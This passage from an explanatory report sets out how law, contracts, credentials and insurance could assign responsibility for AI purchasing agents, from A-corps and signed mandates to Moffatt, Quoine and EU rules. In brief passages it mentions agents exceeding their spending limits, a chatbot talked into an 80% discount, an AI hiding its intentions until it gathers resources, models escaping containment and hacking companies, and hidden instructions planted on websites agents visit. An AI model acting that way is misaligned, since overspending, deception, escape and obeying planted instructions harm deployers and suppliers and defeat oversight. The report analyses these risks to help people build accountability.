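The article separates two tasks. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human principal, so that the law can hold somebody responsible. "Thick" identity divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues compare establishing thick identity to telling identical twins apart. If a court always punishes Anna when her twin Betty misbehaves, Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna.

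One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a public registry would list the A-corp's public keys and what each key permits. The AI that manages the A-corp could give its helpers narrower permissions, such as collecting quotes but not buying.

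If the wholesaler set up an A-corp for purchasing, the registry might show that its agent is allowed to spend up to $5,000 an order until 31 December. The supplier's software could check this in well under a second, and an $8,000 order would be declined like a card payment above the cardholder's limit. If an order passed the check, the A-corp couldn't get out of it by blaming one of its copies, because the law would recognise only the A-corp.

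The A-corp is also supposed to remove the need to count AI agents. Whatever goal an AI manager pursues, it needs money and computing power. If the A-corp causes harm, a court can take its money, which makes the goal harder to reach. The manager therefore has a reason to share its keys only with AI systems that pursue the same goal. A-corps that share keys carelessly will lose their assets and close. Arbel and colleagues argue that, over time, the surviving A-corps will each behave like one agent with coherent goals, however many copies of an AI they contain.

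### Objections to the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need fears or desires to respond to penalties, as long as it avoids actions that would reduce its resources. This argument works for capable agents that plan ahead. It is less convincing for a purchasing agent that misreads an invoice, since a penalty can't deter a mistake the agent doesn't know it is making.

Two other objections concern power. The first is that an AI might behave well until it has enough resources to do serious harm, and an A-corp would help it collect them. The paper's reply is that authorities can see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, while a hostile AI without an A-corp would gather resources in secret. The second objection is that A-corps might come to control much of the economy simply by succeeding. The paper's reply is that governments can tax A-corps and voters can restrict them. Both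 replies assume that governments act in time and keep the power to enforce their decisions.

Suppliers have a more immediate reason for doubt, because Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which the owners normally risk only what they have put into the A-corp. The wholesaler buys about $2 million of goods a month, so with 30 days to pay, its A-corp would owe suppliers roughly that much at any time. If the A-corp held $150,000 and had already passed the goods on to the wholesaler, suppliers could recover only 7.5 cents on the dollar from it, so they would be better off dealing with the wholesaler directly.

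Courts can sometimes make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and the article allows for extending owners' liability if experience shows a need. But careless A-corps go out of business only after others have suffered the loss. The article acknowledges that owners might withdraw an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it. If they can do that freely, the AI manager has less reason to protect those assets.

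For an established wholesaler, thin identity probably solves most of the problem, because the company has assets and can change its agent's instructions. Thick identity would matter more for agents that run for years with little supervision, or whose owners are out of reach.

### Disclosure, a person to call and money to claim

Some useful assurances need no new technology. For example, the wholesaler can state on every order that an AI agent placed it. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act already includes a duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and Chan and colleagues suggest that agent identifiers could help firms comply.

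Disclosing that an agent placed an order helps the supplier's sales manager decide how to check it if it looks strange. If she knows that an agent ordered 400 cartons, she won't treat an email from the same agent as confirmation and will want to speak to a person. The order should therefore name someone who can look in the warehouse instead of just asking the agent again, and who can correct the order and stop the agent. Since a fraudster can also print a name and a phone number, the sales manager should call a number she already has or can find independently.

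A supplier dealing with a new customer may want a bond as well as a name. A bond is a sum that a third party holds and pays out if the customer doesn't pay. On an unpaid $2,000 order, a $1,500 bond would cut the supplier's loss from $1,800 to $300, and the sale would be worthwhile at up to a 40% risk of non-payment instead of 10%.

The bond has to cover this particular order, though. If a dishonest firm showed the same $1,500 bond to 20 suppliers in one morning, the suppliers could lose a total of $34,500 even after the bond paid out. Whoever holds the bond must therefore set part of it aside each time a supplier accepts an order. The design by Ramil and colleagues similarly ties collateral to an agent's actions in advance.

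Insurance could cover larger losses, and Chan and colleagues suggest that records of how often people reject an agent's actions could help insurers set prices. An insurer would face an unusual risk, however, because a bad update to one popular model could lead to claims from hundreds of customers in the same week. The supplier should check what the policy covers, because insurance against fraud may not pay for a genuine order that the wholesaler didn't need.

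### Agents that lie, sellers that don't look and people who had no choice

A forger without the wholesaler's secret key can't easily sign as the wholesaler. But an agent can steal a key, or show no credential and pretend to be a person. Chan and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines, tend to be unreliable. A supplier could demand credentials from every buyer, but it would lose customers who don't have any.

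Sellers can also encourage companies to identify their agents honestly. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, with simpler pages and looser traffic limits, where a seller could require an identifier. Such a channel might have given Perplexity a reason to identify its shopping agent, if Amazon had been willing to serve it. Arbel and colleagues would add legal penalties for false credentials, though these work less well against fraudsters in countries that won't enforce them.

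Other sellers would rather not check. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a system for agent purchases that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as the one that "protects business", but the mandate is checked only if both the seller and the agent's platform have declared support for it (UCP, 2026). A seller that leaves the check off avoids the cost of installing it, never has to refuse a sale, and can later claim ignorance. When both sides want to hide a deal, as in money laundering, neither will ask for credentials.

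For these reasons, Arbel and colleagues want the law to require sellers to verify agents, much as banks must verify their customers, and perhaps share liability if they don't. They also describe a lighter version that would apply only in fields such as finance and healthcare. The lighter version seems more reasonable for a detergent supplier with three staff, which could otherwise spend more checking $700 orders than it would lose to bad ones.

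Credentials are least useful to people who never chose to deal with the agent. Suppose the purchasing agent books the cheapest haulier without checking its safety record, and one of the haulier's lorries hits a cyclist. Unlike a supplier, she had no chance to inspect the agent's mandate or refuse its order. She can read the haulier's name on the lorry, but she can't learn from it that an agent chose the haulier, or whose agent it was.

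Signed records could help her afterwards by connecting the booking to the wholesaler, but she doesn't hold any of them. Under AP2, the agent, the seller and the payment companies may hold copies, but the specification doesn't define how long they must keep them or how anyone else can obtain them. An owner she can trace and insurance that covers strangers would help her more than a perfect check at the time of purchase.

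### The price in privacy and power

A mandate can reveal more than the wholesaler would like. If the supplier reads that the agent may pay up to $11 a carton, it has little reason to quote $10. AP2 requires the agent to show only the limits needed for a particular check, and the credential provider can check the budget without showing it to the seller. For purchases on invoice, an intermediary could check the budget and tell the supplier only whether the purchase is within it. A public registry of A-corps, with spending limits that every supplier can look up, would make bargaining harder.

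Linking agents to people also creates records that others can misuse. Chan and colleagues warn that leaks could expose users to harassment, and that losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. An attacker who learned which websites a valuable agent visits could plant hidden instructions there. These risks are a reason to ask for less proof when the stakes are low. For example, a supplier needs to know who will pay for $20,000 of goods sold on credit, but can send out a price list without knowing who asked for it.

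Whoever issues the credentials gains power over everyone who needs them. In the variant of AP2 where agent companies sign for their users, sellers rely on a list of trusted companies, which might not include a wholesaler that built its own agent. If the law required registration, a mistaken revocation could halt the wholesaler's purchasing in an afternoon, when it has six days of detergent left. Issuers therefore need to publish their criteria, offer a quick appeal and have competitors.

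FIDO's stewardship at least takes AP2 out of Google's sole control. Another route is to build on the EU's digital identity wallets. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that FIDO and a project called WE BUILD see these wallets as a foundation for trust in agents. Using them would move some of the power from payment and technology companies to governments, which can also make mistakes or misuse it. Whichever system becomes standard, the wholesaler should keep a few suppliers who will still take an order over the phone from a buyer they know.

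## Who answers in law for what the agent does

A signed mandate shows a supplier what an agent may buy, but most orders still arrive without one. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent orders far too much detergent, the supplier can't sue a program, so it will seek payment from the wholesaler, which deployed the agent. In most cases the wholesaler will have to pay. Lawyers disagree about why, and the reason matters when an agent has exceeded its limits.

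### Two ways to bind the deployer

One way to attribute an order to the wholesaler is to treat the agent as a tool. A driver who puts coins into a parking machine makes a contract with the company that runs the car park, not with the machine. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* applies the same idea to a dog, according to McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024). The owner has trained the dog to fetch beer from a shop, which bills him. When the dog starts making trips he never authorised, he still has to pay. The dog is an instrument through which he can make contracts, although it isn't his agent in law.

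Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, a software "electronic agent" is, despite the name, legally a tool of whoever uses it. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Minnesota's version of the central rule, *Automated Transactions* in the Minnesota Statutes, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. One of the drafters' examples was a computer that issues a purchase order when it receives certain stock figures. They assumed that such a program would stay within its programming, but they foresaw that AI might change this and left the courts to adapt.

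The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission UNCITRAL (2025) published with an official guide, also covers systems whose output is hard to predict. The parties to a contract can agree how to attribute an automated action. If they haven't, the Model Law attributes it to the person who uses the system to take such actions, even if the outcome was unexpected. A court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The wholesaler meets all three criteria, even if other companies built the agent and trained its model. The UN General Assembly recommended the text to governments in December 2024, but it has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

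The other way to bind the wholesaler is to borrow the law of agency, which has long determined when an employee or broker can commit someone else. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told her she may do and what she can reasonably infer from that. She may also have apparent authority, which binds the principal if the principal's own conduct led others to reasonably believe she had authority.

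Suppose a wholesaler's head of purchasing introduces a new buyer to suppliers as the person who handles all orders, then privately limits her to $5,000. A supplier who has heard only the introduction can probably enforce an $8,000 order for detergent. The buyer's assurance that she had authority wouldn't be enough, because the supplier's belief has to come from something the principal, here the wholesaler, did. A principal can also approve an unauthorised order afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the wholesaler learns about the order and then sells the detergent anyway, it will usually have to pay.

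### What the courts have decided so far

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. A page linked from that answer correctly stated that the airline didn't accept applications after travel.

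Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information the chatbot gave. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages.

The tribunal found only negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given false information on which a customer reasonably relied. It didn't decide whether a chatbot can make a contract, and its decisions don't bind other courts. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users know not to trust AI blindly. Like the airline case, this one concerned information, not purchases.

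The leading decision on programs that trade with each other is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After changing some passwords, it forgot to update its pricing program, which could then no longer read outside prices. Few orders were left on the exchange. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software so that, without market data, it would use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. On 19 April 2017, the exchange's software automatically bought ether for two other customers at about that price, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

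Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake that B2C2 should have recognised, but four of the five judges disagreed. The programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority therefore asked what B2C2's programmer knew between writing the software and the moment the contracts formed, and found that he hadn't set the fallback price to exploit other people's mistakes. The customers' mistake was also about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

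The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the cancellation. Any human trader who saw the prices would have known that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2 realised it the next morning. No third party had acquired rights in the meantime, and the trades were easy to reverse.

The majority's test is hard to apply to a purchasing agent that runs on a language model, because nobody programmed its decision to split the detergent order. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". A court might examine what the head of purchasing knew, what whoever wrote the instructions knew, or what the agent's log contains, and these could lead to different conclusions.

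*Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity called the shopping agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". But the judges were interpreting a computer-access law, not contract law. There still seems to be no leading decision on whether a purchase by such an agent binds its deployer.

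### A $50,000 order against a $5,000 limit

Suppose a supplier offers 5,000 cartons of detergent at $10 each, and the purchasing agent accepts. Its instructions limit it to $5,000 an order, but nobody built the limit into the purchasing system. The order would last 11 months at 15 cartons a day. The head of purchasing discovers the order that afternoon and tells the supplier not to deliver.

If the agent is a tool, the order is the wholesaler's own act. The $5,000 limit is a private setting, and a supplier who didn't know about it can enforce the order unless the general law of mistake excuses the wholesaler. UETA adds a right to undo errors, but only for an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with the other side's program. It doesn't help a firm whose own agent made the error.

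Under agency law, the agent had no actual authority to spend $50,000, so the supplier must show apparent authority. The supplier has a strong case if the wholesaler had told suppliers that the agent handles all its orders and had already paid for a $40,000 order without complaint. If every earlier order was worth about $2,000, the supplier should probably have called somebody at the wholesaler before accepting one 25 times as large.

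The supplier's position is much weaker if the wholesaler had told it about the limit, because it then can't reasonably believe that the agent had authority. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the order still counts as the wholesaler's, but courts are reluctant to hold a party to a deal that the other side knew it hadn't agreed to.

A wholesaler may be able to escape a contract if its agent orders 5,000 cartons instead of 500 and the mistake is obvious. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term, and deliberately ignoring an obvious mistake counts as knowledge. If the supplier should have known of the mistake but didn't, a court may set the contract aside only if the supplier also behaved unconscionably.

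| What the supplier knew | If the agent is a tool | Under agency law |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler had paid for orders of this size before | Enforceable | Enforceable, through apparent authority |
| Every earlier order was worth about $2,000 | Probably enforceable, unless the mistake was obvious | Doubtful, because the supplier had reason to ask |
| The agent's limit was $5,000 | Probably not enforceable | Not enforceable |
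| The agent had obviously added a zero | Probably not enforceable | Probably not enforceable |

The "probably" in the tool column is there because of *Quoine*. The wholesaler's real mistake was assuming that its agent would obey the limit. A court that followed the Singapore majority closely might treat this as a mistake about how the software would work, which doesn't undo a contract. Agency law avoids this problem because its test is only what the supplier could reasonably believe.

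Under an optional rule in the UNCITRAL model law, the supplier couldn't rely on the order if the wholesaler could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the wholesaler didn't expect it. A letter about the $5,000 limit would be strong evidence for the second condition. The first is less certain. Language models are known to break instructions sometimes, so the supplier could argue that a firm that relied on an instruction alone should have expected a breach. As the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out, "the unexpected is to be expected of AI". A wholesaler that had built the limit into its purchasing system, and then suffered a freak fault, would have a better case.

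If the supplier's software accepted the order overnight, no one at the supplier knew about it at the time. A court following the *Quoine* majority would ask whether the programmer had designed the software to profit from buyers' mistakes, while a court following Mance would ask what a sales manager would have thought on seeing the order.

A supplier could also have talked the agent into the purchase. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British firm's chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the firm cancelled. Someone who needs an hour to extract a discount has good reason to doubt that the firm approves of it. But the firm had let its chatbot produce a working coupon code, which a customer could cite as evidence that the firm approved.

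Even if the supplier wins, it may not receive the full $50,000. If it still has the cartons and can sell them to others, its loss is closer to its lost profit, which at a 10% margin is $5,000. The wholesaler can therefore save a lot by objecting before the goods leave the supplier's warehouse.

### Whether software can be an agent in law

The main objection to applying agency law to AI agents is that agency is a relationship between persons. Software can't agree to act for a principal, owe it loyalty or pay compensation for exceeding its authority. If agency law binds principals because agents have enforceable duties, it is odd to use it to hold a principal liable for the acts of software, which has no such duties.

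One option is to make the software a legal person, as the law did with companies. Gilbert + Tobin cite the Canadian commentator Mortimer, who argues that firms might then use their AI systems as scapegoats. The agent would also have no assets to pay a customer's claim unless the law required somebody to fund it, as in the proposal for A-corps.

The legal scholar Lauren Scholz suggests the more modest solution of treating algorithms as "constructive agents" only when deciding whether a contract binds the company that uses them. They would have no rights or legal personality. This seems to answer most of the objection. Apparent authority depends on what the principal did and what the third party could believe, so a supplier doesn't need to know whether the agent owes anyone loyalty.

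Another commentator, Oliver, would treat a firm that sets up an AI program to make contracts as making an open offer to accept whatever terms the program negotiates. This approach does not rely on agency law, and courts would never have to decide what a program believed or intended, which Oliver expects to be difficult, unpredictable and expensive.

The open offer is simple, but it lets the agent bind the business to almost any terms. It would commit the wholesaler to 5,000 cartons, and it would commit a General Motors dealer to selling a car for $1 because a user got its chatbot to agree to that price. Courts would need the law of mistake to prevent such results, and they would then have to decide who knew what after all.

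Scholz also objects to the tool route because a firm's vague instructions, such as "keep the catalogue in stock at the lowest cost", may not show enough intention to support a particular promise. The objection has some force in theory, but in practice it would let firms with the vaguest instructions escape their contracts most easily, which a court is unlikely to want.

The two approaches give the same answer for nearly all of the wholesaler's 1,000 monthly orders. They differ mainly when an order is so strange that a careful supplier would have asked about it. Agency law seems fairer in those cases, because it protects suppliers who relied on what the wholesaler did and gives the others a reason to check with the wholesaler. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will, but adds that the model law isn't meant to displace the law of agency, so a country could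 use both.

### Settling the question in a contract

The wholesaler and its regular suppliers can address legal responsibility in their contracts without waiting for a court. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), published in draft in May 2026, contains clauses that firms could add to their agreements. The European Law Institute, a research body developing the terms with UNCITRAL, hasn't yet approved them.

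In the draft, each firm answers for its own system's actions, with a possible exception for an "unexpected outcome". The firms can define this as an action outside the limits in their contract, one nobody could reasonably expect, or one outside the limits the user set. The $50,000 order would fall under the last definition even if the supplier had never seen the $5,000 limit. A supplier is therefore better off with the first definition, with the dollar limit written into the contract.

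One version also requires the wholesaler to object promptly, or else the order stands. This is a sensible compromise because it protects the wholesaler against its agent's worst errors but doesn't let the wholesaler wait to see whether the price of detergent rises before deciding whether to object.

A contract should also settle whose terms apply. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, gives the example of a procurement agent that places a routine order after the supplier has changed its limit on liability, when nobody at the buyer has read the new wording. A court might find that the buyer accepted through its earlier instructions, the agent's click or the payment, and the terms could be different at each of those moments. Patel recommends saving the exact terms in force when each order closes, and logging separately what the user instructed, what the system inferred, what the seller presented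 and what the agent accepted.

### When an agent causes harm

Attributing an order to the wholesaler doesn't settle who pays for damage. The cyclist hit by a lorry after the agent booked an unvetted haulier has no contract with anyone involved. She can sue the driver and the haulier, but if the haulier has no money or insurance, she may seek compensation from the companies behind the agent.

| Company | Likely ground for a claim | Main obstacle |
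|---|---|---|
| Deployer, here the wholesaler | It was careless in choosing limits, testing the agent or supervising it | Proving what reasonable care required |
| Platform that supplies the agent | It broke its contract with the deployer, was careless, or sold defective software | Contract terms that exclude or cap liability |
| Model developer | It was careless or supplied a defective model | Proving that the model caused the harm, not the instructions or tools |

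The usual claim is negligence, for which the cyclist would have to show that the wholesaler owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her injury. A firm would look careless if it told its agent to minimise freight costs and never mentioned safety, but would be much harder to blame if it allowed only vetted hauliers, tested the agent and read its logs.

An agent can still cause harm when the firm using it has taken reasonable care. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if such care can't eliminate the risk. An employer usually pays for harm that employees negligently cause in their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. Because software isn't an employee, a firm that replaces a careless buyer with a careless agent might escape liability it would have had for the buyer's mistakes. Courts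 or legislators could extend the employer's rule to agents. Firms would then pay for some accidents they couldn't have prevented, but they, unlike the people harmed, receive the savings from using agents.

In many countries, negligence law rarely compensates a stranger who lost only money, although losses caused by careless information are an exception, as in *Moffatt*. If a wholesaler's faulty agent leaves a haulier without work by booking and then cancelling its lorries, the haulier's contract with the wholesaler will matter more than negligence law.

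The law is least settled where an agent does something that nobody asked for. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of containment and hacked other companies, Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear legal answer to who was liable. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on whoever designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence.

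### Contracts and insurance that leave the loss with the deployer

A deployer that has paid for its agent's mistake will want to recover the money from the agent's supplier, but often can't. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers typically provide software "as is", without promising that it is accurate or fit for its purpose. They exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer paid. If they promise to cover claims by outsiders, the promise usually applies to intellectual property claims, not to claims over wrong orders.

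The fault that went unnoticed for five days, for example, would cost the wholesaler $207,000. If the wholesaler pays $2,000 a month for the agent and the cap is one year's fees, it could recover at most $24,000 and would bear the other $183,000 itself, even if the supplier was entirely to blame. If the contract classed the whole loss as indirect, the wholesaler would recover nothing.

Suppliers can reasonably argue for caps on their liability because they don't know whether a customer will use the agent to order paper towels or run a payroll, and the customer sets the permissions. A supplier that charges $2,000 for a subscription would have to charge far more if it accepted unlimited liability. The argument is weaker for faults that only the supplier can prevent, such as an update that makes the agent ignore its instructions.

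Clifford Chance suggests that customers with valuable contracts negotiate higher caps, wider indemnities and rights to audit the system. A wholesaler with a standard subscription probably can't, but it should at least make sure it can obtain the logs, suspend the agent and get the supplier's help in an investigation. It should also limit the agent's permissions to keep potential losses affordable.

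Insurance may not fill the gap. General liability policies mostly cover injury and damage to property, so they wouldn't pay for unwanted detergent. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add to these policies standard exclusions for generative AI, written by Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording for the industry. Under the broadest exclusion, an insurer might refuse to defend the wholesaler against the cyclist's claim because a language model chose the haulier. The exclusions are optional, so the wholesaler has to check whether its own policy includes one.

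Cybercrime policies may also fail to cover an agent that spends too much using its own password, because they typically cover break-ins and fraud, and this is neither. Some insurers sell separate cover for AI errors. Before buying it, the wholesaler should ask the insurer to answer a specific question in writing, such as whether the policy would pay if the agent ordered 5,000 cartons without any outside interference.

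### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI systems, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her harm. She doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

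Several parts of the directive suit claims about AI agents:

- A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.
- A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise from updates under its control.
- Someone who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer.
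- A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

The directive will nevertheless do little for the wholesaler. It compensates only natural persons, for death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover unwanted stock, lost profits or a deleted business database, so it wouldn't have helped PocketOS.

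The directive protects claimants like the cyclist, but she would still have trouble using it against the agent's manufacturer. She would have to convince a court that purchasing software is defective if it books a haulier without checking safety, and that this defect caused the collision. A person hurt by an agent that controls machinery or a building's heating would have a much more direct claim.

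For other claims, national negligence laws still apply. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault by AI companies easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### When the law requires a person to be involved

No general rule in the EU or the US requires a person to approve what a business agent does. The EU AI Act does require human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These are AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, managing workers, judging individuals' creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance.

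Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the system appears to present a serious risk, deployers must suspend its use.

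These duties were to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Neither article requires approval of every action, which would be a weak safeguard given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers stopped. A firm could comply by monitoring the system well and having a reliable way to stop it. It would struggle to comply by sending a buyer 50 approval requests a day with no time to read them, because she would have neither the support nor a realistic chance to notice faults.

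Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may make such a decision only if a contract with that person requires it, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

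A firm can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone sign off on an automated decision without properly considering it. The reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an automated score can itself be a decision if a lender draws heavily on it when deciding whether to grant credit. An agent's recommendation could count as a decision for the same reason if staff almost always follow it.

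The two laws leave out most purchasing and reach some processes that look just as routine:

| Process that a firm might give to an agent | High-risk under the AI Act? | Covered by Article 22 of the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering detergent from a company | No | No |
| Refunding a customer $20 | No | Usually not, because the effect is small |
| Screening job applicants | Yes | Yes, if no person properly considers the result |
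| Assigning warehouse tasks by each worker's behaviour | Yes | Possibly, depending on the effect |
| Deciding whether a café's sole owner may buy on credit | Usually yes | Probably, if she is refused automatically |
| Deciding the same for a limited company | No | Generally not |
| Settling a home insurance claim | No | Probably, if the amount matters to the person |

The wholesaler's purchasing agent can move into a regulated category without any change to its software. If the firm starts using it to choose self-employed drivers instead of haulage companies, the agent is selecting people for work, which the AI Act lists as a high-risk use. A firm that puts a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use can also legally become its provider, with the design duties of Article 14 as well as a deployer's duties. The head of purchasing should therefore have someone check the list whenever she gives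 the agent a new task, particularly one that involves decisions about people.
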